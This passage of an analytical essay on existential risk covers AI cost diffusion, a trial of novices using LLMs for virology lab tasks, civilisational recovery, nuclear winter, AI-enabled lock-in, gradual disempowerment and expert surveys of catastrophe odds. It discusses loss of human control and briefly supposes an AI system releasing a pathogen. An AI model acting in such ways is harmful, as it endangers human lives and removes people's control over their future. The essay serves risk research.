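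*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by estimating the price of running a whole test. It found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a job that cost $1,000 would cost $1 to $8 three years later.

Better algorithms and cheaper hardware each explain part of this decline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the team's figures for open models. Hardware improved by about 1.3 times a year, and algorithms by 3.22 times on a graduate-level science test, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Together these cut the cost of reaching a given score to about a quarter each year. Competition between sellers probably explains much of the remaining fall in prices. Sellers could reverse that part by raising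 prices, as Carlson expects may happen with DNA, but nobody can undo the improvement in algorithms.

The cost of a model includes training it as well as running it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly threefold each year.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on these tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. The falling price of a given level of ability matters more for diffusion, because if that level is enough to help someone cause a disaster, they don't need to pay for the best models.

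### Wider access and a head start for defenders

Greater efficiency also helps whoever is already ahead. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which every actor can get better performance for the same money. As efficiency improves, the largest investor therefore reaches a dangerous capability first, and by the time smaller investors reach it, the largest has more advanced capabilities.

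Suppose the leader spends 27 times as much on training as a smaller developer, and efficiency triples every year. The smaller developer then reaches each capability three years after the leader, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the leader is responsible, defenders could have those three years to study the danger and prepare, using better AI than any attacker has.

The measured delay for open models is much shorter. Epoch AI put it at about four months in May 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks that July. When efficiency triples every year, four months corresponds to a 1.4-fold difference in training resources, and seven months to a 1.9-fold difference. Small groups can therefore get models close behind the leaders from well-resourced developers who release them, without waiting until they can afford to train such models themselves. Once people have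 copied the weights, the developers cannot recall them.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use this time to strengthen its defences, because trying to stop the spread forever would fail and require ever more intrusive controls. She compares this to a hypothetical nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil, which naturally contains traces of uranium.

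Toner's objection applies to controls on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, but not to controls on the most advanced systems, which still need enormous computing clusters that governments can monitor. She also supports keeping new models private for months or years, because this lengthens the buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion. For pandemics, this could include better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. Adaptation acts mainly on the last step in the table above, so it could still help after attempts to limit access have failed.

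DNA screening, one of the measures Toner lists as useful, gives an idea of how long adaptation takes. Full enforcement in October 2027 comes 29 months after the executive order of May 2025, and the measure covers only federally funded buyers in one country. If open models follow the leaders by four to seven months, a government that needed 29 months would have to start about two years before the first company built the dangerous capability. Toner accordingly wants more effort to forecast what models will soon be able to do. She also admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone suddenly finds a way to make models already in circulation more capable.

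### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A model's price and availability are weak evidence of whether someone could use it to make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that tested this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on steps in producing a virus.

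Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

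The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main measure could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who attended regularly, the difference in cell culture was significant.

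After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that was not in their original plan. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. Under the model, the probability that AI helped was 85.5%.

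The AI group also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. With more time, some people in the AI group might have finished the tasks.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

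Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, funded the work, and both have an interest in the subject. Each had a representative on the advisory board and gave advice, but Hong and colleagues write that neither had authority over the design. The team registered its main measure before participants started work, which made it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

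### Why the models did not help more

Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people may pick up more easily by watching than by reading. But more than half of the group without AI learned cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to learn than specialists think, even though very few participants mastered the whole sequence.

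The models also hindered participants by often giving incorrect answers in a task that required choosing the right materials. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed the participants' conversations and also found that the models were frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial a less reliable guide to newer models, because a developer can correct a model's mistakes without the user acquiring any new skill. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology tools released since the trial make fewer errors of this kind.

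The participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, although everyone had received four hours of training. But in the only task where the researchers could check, participants who used the models more did not do better, so more practice might not have helped much.

Someone with scientific training would be better able to notice a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question, so AI might help a trained group more than it helped these beginners. This gap is important because Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an experienced specialist.

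### Planning studies, knowledge tests and estimates of risk

Most earlier public studies with human participants tested whether people could find information or write a plan. In one such RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a language model. Even with a good plan, those teams would still have had to do the practical work that most participants failed to complete in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Few earlier studies tested that practical work, and those that Hong and colleagues found were short or had ten or fewer participants.

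Results on tests of expert knowledge looked more alarming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology problems, expert virologists averaged about 22% in 2025, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The AI group in the trial had access to o3 and still did no better on the core tasks. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language, so it measures what a model can tell someone who already knows what to ask.

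*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* includes a scenario in which AI raises the share of capable graduates by ten percentage points. In the trial, the 95% interval for the difference on the core tasks runs from about ten points worse with AI to seven points better, so the trial does not support a ten-point increase for beginners using mid-2025 models. It does not refute the scenario, which concerns people with more education and possibly better AI.

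If AI made 1.4 times as many people capable of an attack, the hazard rate in Sotos's formula would rise by the same factor. Ordinary growth of 10% a year in the number of capable people would produce the same increase in about three and a half years. A 2.6-fold increase, the top of the interval, would take about ten years.

But the participants were far from being able to carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. A real attacker would have to do all of this without being caught, and then get past whatever defences existed. Even a successful attack might not be an existential catastrophe.

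## Evidence on whether civilization could recover

A disaster that kills billions is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers. No global civilisation has ever collapsed, so the evidence on recovery comes from smaller disasters, rough calculations about survivors, and models of climate and food. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, very few people have spent serious time on the question, possibly because it spans history, economics and biology.

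### Recovery from past disasters

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of the world's population. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little to hold back the continent's technology or economy, according to a video script by A Happier World that summarises part of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, which killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings.

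Rome's population shrank dramatically in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. But Rome is only one city, and London had passed that peak more than a century earlier. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, writes in a passage quoted by Grist that a peasant in Spain may barely have noticed the empire's fall. Some skills did disappear, however. Builders mostly lost the Roman art of making concrete and did not recover it until 1824, even though they could still study the Pantheon.

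In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied 154 prehistoric population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough index of population, and counted a downturn when the index fell well below its expected trend. Half of the downturns lasted 98 years or less, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. When a downturn ended, the index was still lower than at the start in 86% of cases, and it had returned to 90% of its earlier level in only about 40%.

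Regions with more frequent downturns tended to withstand later ones better and recover faster. Jehn (2024) infers that modern civilisation might recover slowly because it has had little practice. But the correlation may partly arise because regions that recover quickly have time for more downturns. Riris and colleagues also had no clear evidence of what caused 65 of the 154 downturns, and Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, warn that researchers often link climate change to social upheaval merely because the dates seem to match. At the remote site they studied in the north of Ireland, people stayed throughout the climate swings of the last thousand years.

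Local disasters are weak evidence about recovery from a global collapse because survivors could get food and materials from undamaged places, as people rebuilding Hiroshima could. No known disaster has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so the cases that matter most have no close precedent. Most medieval plague survivors knew how to grow food, whereas people in rich countries now depend on machinery, fuel and long supply chains. But modern survivors would have some advantages, including millions of books and plenty of useful scrap.

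### How many people would have to survive?

Rodriguez, who had earlier estimated the probability of nuclear war, asked in 2020 whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction within about a generation. By collapse she meant that nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, fail for more than six months. She considered three cases:

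| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure destroyed, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure destroyed, more severe nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

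In the first case, she doubted that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the remaining food and other supplies would last billions of people only several months to a year. She expected violent competition to reduce the survivors to between 10 and 100 million, who could then live on what was left for perhaps a year to a decade. This "grace period" would give people who had never farmed or fished time to learn. A commenter on the essay argued that even this was too pessimistic, because a pandemic that killed half of humanity would also halve the demand for food, while leaving crops in the fields and most machinery working.

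Rodriguez considered the objection that city dwellers might not learn to feed themselves in time. Her example was the Franklin expedition, whose members starved in the Arctic although the Inuit had lived there for generations. They lacked very specific local knowledge, such as how to find seals' breathing holes in the ice. She replied that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves, and that a popular survival handbook contains most of the knowledge such expeditions lacked.

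A population of 800,000 survivors might also be too scattered to have enough children together. Rodriguez put the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. She calculated that if the survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area only about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She ignored seas and mountains and assumed that the bands wanted to meet, which they might not if they feared infection.

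Her main argument was that humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out. Suppose the survivors form 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, the chance is 45%, though she thought 99% was much too high for groups of that size.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance of one event that killed every group, such as a disaster in the only region still fit for farming, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledged that correlation between groups would make her figures too low. She also spent only one to ten hours on most of the questions and didn't account for a second catastrophe. Her work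 gives good reasons to think that extinction is harder to cause than it looks, but it doesn't measure the probability.

### Rebuilding industry

Jehn estimated that survivors reduced to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years to return to an industrial society, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allowed roughly 2,000 years for establishing agriculture, 2,500 for building complex pre-industrial societies and 500 for industrialising. The 2,500-year figure has the best support because it comes from a study of 23 historical regions. The 2,000-year figure rests partly on his reading that recovery from most prehistoric declines took 100 to 500 years, but only 31% of the downturns in Riris and colleagues' study lasted that long. He also assumed favourable conditions for all three stages.

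The history of farming is more reassuring than that of industrialisation. People invented farming independently in several places once the climate had stabilised after the last ice age, but industrialisation happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread. Rodriguez described two possible explanations in a draft written in 2019 and 2020, and a single case isn't enough to decide between them. Rome and Song dynasty China may have come close to industrialising and been unlucky, in which case another society would probably manage it. Or Britain may have had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

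Rodriguez expected survivors to industrialise faster than humanity did the first time, because they could learn from old machines and books. In her best case, recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years, and in her pessimistic case between 1,000 and 33,000. She put the odds of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%, but this accounts only for the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone during rebuilding. For this estimate, she assumed that people would succeed given enough time, which is the main point in dispute. She has since called the draft outdated and said she considers permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she did then.

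Britain industrialised with easily reached coal, much of which has since been burned worldwide. MacAskill's book, as summarised by A Happier World, treats this as a serious obstacle to recovery and a reason to stop burning the rest. Rodriguez was less worried because one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's total output in 1850, and survivors could also make charcoal from wood. The two views are compatible, since there may be enough accessible coal for one recovery now but not after another century of mining or several collapses.

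Books could preserve germ theory, crop rotation and basic chemistry. Rodriguez counted 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries with very dry regions that nuclear war would probably spare, where books could last for centuries. Books would preserve much less of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought necessary for making nuclear weapons, and such knowledge must also matter for making turbines or microchips. Farmers may also not dare to try new methods if their village grows barely enough to eat, because one failed trial could mean starvation.

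A society that rebuilds after a collapse would regain dangerous technology as well as useful technology, so it could collapse again. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, therefore gives each later civilisation its own time of perils. Each one would have to survive a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis and do without most of the fossil fuels, though it might learn from its predecessor's mistakes.

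Civilisation's chance of reaching lasting safety after a collapse can be lower than its chance of rebuilding, because it may collapse again. Suppose, with invented figures, that civilisation has a 90% chance of rebuilding after each collapse, and that each rebuilt civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety before it collapses again. The chance of eventually reaching safety after the first collapse is then about 82%. If depleted resources reduce the chance of rebuilding to 60% after the second collapse, 30% after the third and zero after that, the chance of reaching safety falls to about 61%.

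Haydn Belfield reviewed these questions in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of the book *How Worlds Collapse*. He summarized his conclusions in a comment on A Happier World's script, saying that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. If they were, a society could rebuild its industry and still lose much of its potential.

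### Nuclear winter and famine

Most deaths from a large nuclear war might be from hunger in countries that were not bombed. Burning cities would produce soot, and any that reached the upper atmosphere would spread around the world and block sunlight, reducing or destroying harvests for years.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, modelled six nuclear wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* reports that 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people directly in the largest scenario, and that 255 million people starve within two years in the smallest.

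The largest scenario would kill about two-thirds of the present world population, which puts it between Rodriguez's first two cases. These figures assume that international trade stops and that food goes only to as many people as it can keep alive. Governments could save lives by switching to hardier crops and continuing to trade, or cause more deaths by hoarding food.

Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species*, a review published in 2025, contrasts Xia and colleagues' results with work by Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. They disagree about how much material would burn in a modern city and whether the fires would be intense enough to lift the smoke above the rain clouds. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* also lists the number of cities attacked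 and the duration of the cooling as uncertainties. If only a tenth as much soot reached the upper atmosphere, the climate effect of a war between the United States and Russia would be closer to that of the smaller scenarios.

In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, the US National Academies (2025) found large gaps in the evidence, from the behaviour of the fires to the effect on food supplies. The report did not settle the dispute, which matters greatly for the number of deaths but less for the chance of extinction. According to the 2025 review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Rodriguez reached a similar conclusion while assuming a severe nuclear winter. She noted that the Southern Hemisphere would cool much less than the Northern, so farming might continue in places such as Australia and New Zealand.

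### Pandemics and lasting climate change

A pandemic would kill people but leave infrastructure intact. If half of humanity died, each survivor would have twice as much good farmland and easily extracted fuel. This advantage would fade if too few people remained to maintain the infrastructure. Petrol and diesel spoil within about five to ten years, wooden buildings last for decades, and reinforced concrete lasts for a few centuries. The pathogen might also persist, which would discourage groups from meeting and trading. An engineered disease could also reach regions that a nuclear war would spare.

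Severe climate change would happen more slowly than nuclear winter and leave far more people alive at first. But warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years, while nuclear winter would end within about a decade. This is the main reason Rodriguez gave for becoming more worried about stagnation. Farming may have become possible only after the last ice age, because the climate was unusually stable. If so, people in a hotter, less stable world might be unable to grow enough food to support industry, even if they had the books and tools they needed.

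The archaeological record only weakly supports the idea that climate shocks are harder to recover from than other shocks. Climate-driven downturns had the lowest average recovery scores in Riris and colleagues' study, but the differences between causes could easily have been due to chance. None of the prehistoric shocks involved warming as large as the worst projections for the coming centuries. If climate change caused a collapse, recovery could therefore be less likely than after a pandemic that killed more people.

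### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Humanity dies out only if all three fail:

probability of extinction = P(prevention fails) × P(response then fails) × P(resilience then fails).

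For example, if the probabilities are 10%, 20% and 1%, the chance of extinction is 0.02%. Halving any one halves the result, so a society that spends everything on prevention may miss cheaper opportunities elsewhere. A cut of one percentage point reduces the risk most in the layer that is already strongest. Cutting the last figure from 1% to zero would eliminate the risk, while cutting the first from 10% to 9% would remove only a tenth of it. Resilience must include the ability to rebuild if it is to cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

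Each probability in the formula is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. This matters because one event can damage several layers at once. A nuclear war would destroy many of the hospitals, ports and governments that were supposed to organise the response, so an analyst who assumed they would work as well as in peacetime would underestimate the risk of extinction.

The chance of no recovery after a catastrophe is also not enough to judge a policy by. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that this chance can rise while the total risk falls, if a policy mainly prevents disasters from which people would have recovered. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 2% chance of a permanent one. If a catastrophe happens, the chance of no recovery is 2 in 10, or 20%. A policy that cuts the 8% to 2% and the 2% to 1.5% raises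 that chance to 43% (1.5 in 3.5), even though it makes both kinds of catastrophe less likely.

### Could another intelligent species replace us?

If humans died out, another species might eventually build a civilisation, but Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) give reasons for doubt in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which may stay habitable for only about another billion. They argue that this late arrival makes most sense if some of the necessary steps are so improbable that they usually take longer than a planet's lifetime.

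*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills et al., 2025) offers another explanation. Complex life may have had to wait until the atmosphere contained enough oxygen, and may then have evolved about as soon as it could. The evidence for either explanation is weak because it comes from one planet, and only a planet that had produced intelligent life could have observers to study the question.

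If only humans died out, apes, crows and other clever animals might survive, and a new technological species would evolve more easily from them than from microbes. But complex animals existed for more than 500 million years before any of them developed advanced technology, so their survival would not guarantee a successor. Even if one appeared, it might not value the things that would have made the human future worth having.

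### Lock-in without mass death

A disaster can be permanent without killing anyone. Rulers and institutions have always ended eventually, because leaders die, successors reinterpret their instructions, and rivals overthrow them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI able to do all the mental work humans do could remove these causes of change.

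They argue that digital storage can preserve information almost perfectly, because computers can compare many copies and correct errors. This information could include a detailed statement of an institution's goals and AI systems that understood those goals and could apply them to new cases. Copies of these systems could run the institution without ageing, and restore any copy that had drifted from the original. If the institution was also stronger than any possible rival, nobody could overthrow it. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

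This is a claim about what would be technically possible, not a forecast. Somebody would have to build the AI and make it reliably follow the chosen goals, which no one yet knows how to do. One group would have to gain overwhelming power, or the major powers would have to agree on a shared institution. The founders might choose to leave room for change. A long-lived institution could be good for humanity, for example if it did nothing except prevent wars of extermination.

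*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument. MacAskill argues that events other than extinction can also have lasting effects. Besides institutions run by AI, he discusses leaders who could live indefinitely, people who deliberately keep their own values or those of the digital beings they create from changing, and settlers who could defend distant star systems against any attacker. If any of these is likely this century, the values people hold when it happens could have effects that last as long as those of their survival.

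It is hard to predict which early choices would last. A later regime could replace a country's improved laws before anything becomes permanent. Mogensen's worry about improving values for the very long run therefore still applies to most reforms. It applies less to decisions made just before a lock-in, but nobody knows when or whether one will happen.

### Gradual loss of control

Humans could also lose control of their future without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments and companies have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. This need gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI increasingly takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. For example, a government that raises its revenue from automated companies depends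 less on the consent of its citizens.

Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that profit from automation may lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-made media may make the change seem normal. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. Each step could look sensible to the people who took it, since refusing would leave them behind their competitors.

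Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a similar process in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights build up together. Society becomes steadily less able to cope, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Harms such as gradual disempowerment accumulate. Each year leaves people with fewer skills and less influence, so the next year starts from a worse position. The accumulated damage may also raise the yearly chance of a sudden catastrophe. With a state risk such as nuclear war, a year without a war leaves the world undamaged, and the next year may be no more dangerous than the last, but the probability that a war will have happened at some point grows as the years pass.

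Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count losses of this kind separately:

total existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

Food stores and seed banks would not reduce the risk of permanent loss that happens without a catastrophe. Suppose that risk is 2%, and that a catastrophe has a 10% probability and, if it happens, a 10% chance of no recovery. The total risk of permanent loss is then 3%, and even a perfect plan for rebuilding would remove only one percentage point.

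The most obvious objection is that a slow process gives people time to notice and reverse it. Societies have reversed harmful trends before, and voters and governments may act while they still have power. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that delegating work to AI need not be permanent if people keep the expertise and backup systems to do the work themselves. But a legal right to switch a system off is of little use if a country's hospitals and food supply would fail without it. Whether people can regain control therefore depends on how much disruption taking it back would cause, which can increase every year even if the law stays the same.

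Another objection is that supporters have explained how control could erode but have not shown that the loss would be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, left human disempowerment out of their study of loss of control because it was so uncertain. They also found that definitions differ on whether the loss must be permanent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes some losses of control that people could reverse, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear way to regain control. To estimate existential risk, a probability of "loss of control" in the EU's sense would have to be multiplied by the probability of no recovery, and there is no historical case from which to calculate that second probability.

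## Expert estimates of catastrophe and extinction

When there are no past cases to count, researchers often ask well-informed people for their best guesses. In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire about the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians, among others:

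| Threat | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for the probability of extinction from all causes was 19%. For AI, the median estimates for a disaster that kills a billion people and for extinction were equal, as would be expected if every AI disaster that killed a billion people went on to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median estimate for extinction was one hundredth of the estimate for a disaster that kills a billion people.

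Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero, and their report doesn't give the number of respondents. Several respondents wanted to add a totalitarian world government to the list of risks, which questions about deaths could not cover. The 19% estimate still became a standard figure, and Thorstad cites it alongside Ord's one in six to show how much risk longtermists expect this century. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since it records the guesses of people who chose to attend a conference on the subject long before today's AI systems existed.

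### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a much more elaborate exercise from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Those contests mostly covered political and economic questions with answers due within two years. Participants first made their own forecasts, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. FRI offered prizes for good arguments.

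A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The medians for 2100 below come from FRI's summary of its AI results, its summary of the nuclear results and, for pathogens, Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*:

| Threat | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
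| AI | 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogens | Over 70 superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. For all threats combined, FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction among experts, and 9% and 1% among superforecasters.

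The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how likely each group thought extinction would be if a catastrophe happened. It divides the group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate, and the result can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual ratios. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction at 0.5%, 0.1% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, which gives a ratio of 5%, but the individual ratios are 50%, 1% and 50%, with a median of 50%.

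The chance of no recovery should also be higher than these ratios, because they include extinction but not permanent collapse or lock-in. Under the tournament's definitions, a bloodless takeover by a permanent dictatorship would not count as a catastrophe.

### Disagreement about likelihood and about finality

The experts' higher estimates of extinction could come from thinking a catastrophe more likely, or from thinking it more likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the experts' figures by the superforecasters' separates the two:

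| Threat | Gap on catastrophe | Gap on extinction if a catastrophe happens | Total gap on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 times | 1.4 times | 7.9 times |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 times | 3.7 times | 7.4 times |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 times | 27 times | 100 times |

On AI, the groups mainly disagreed about whether a catastrophe would happen. Sceptics doubted that AI would advance far enough in time, or that people would give it control of critical systems. They also argued that killing people in remote places would be difficult and pointless.

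Different views about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a closing survey, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people without it. The AI experts' median was 6% instead of 2%, so the gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold. For extinction by 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the medians were 3% and 7%, so some of the disagreement seems to be about how long a disaster would take to follow.

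The groups disagreed more about whether a nuclear catastrophe would be final. FRI suggests that the main reason was disagreement about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Participants also noted that most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on isolated Pacific islands or in the Arctic might escape.

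The hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens is the largest but also the least reliable, because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, whereas the superforecasters' medians add up to about 0.2 such attacks. Yet the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to much larger disasters from engineered pathogens by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Team discussion might have exposed the mismatch, but FRI excluded the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens from these discussions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

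Discussion changed few minds on the other threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They consider this less puzzling if people seek evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others. Participants' general outlook may therefore have influenced their estimates as much as their knowledge of each threat did.

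The groups disagreed less about priorities. FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, and both groups gave AI the largest share. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of the risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second.

### Newer panels

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI estimates are dated. FRI now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, FRI asked the panel in late spring 2026 for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

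In 2022, the tournament's AI experts estimated 0.35% for 2030 and 5% for the later date, while the superforecasters estimated 0.01% and 0.73%. The fall from 5% to 2% doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the two panels consisted of different people and the newer one had less time left before each date. The newer panel's 2030 estimate implies a higher yearly risk, since 0.3% in under five years is a faster rate than 0.35% in about eight.

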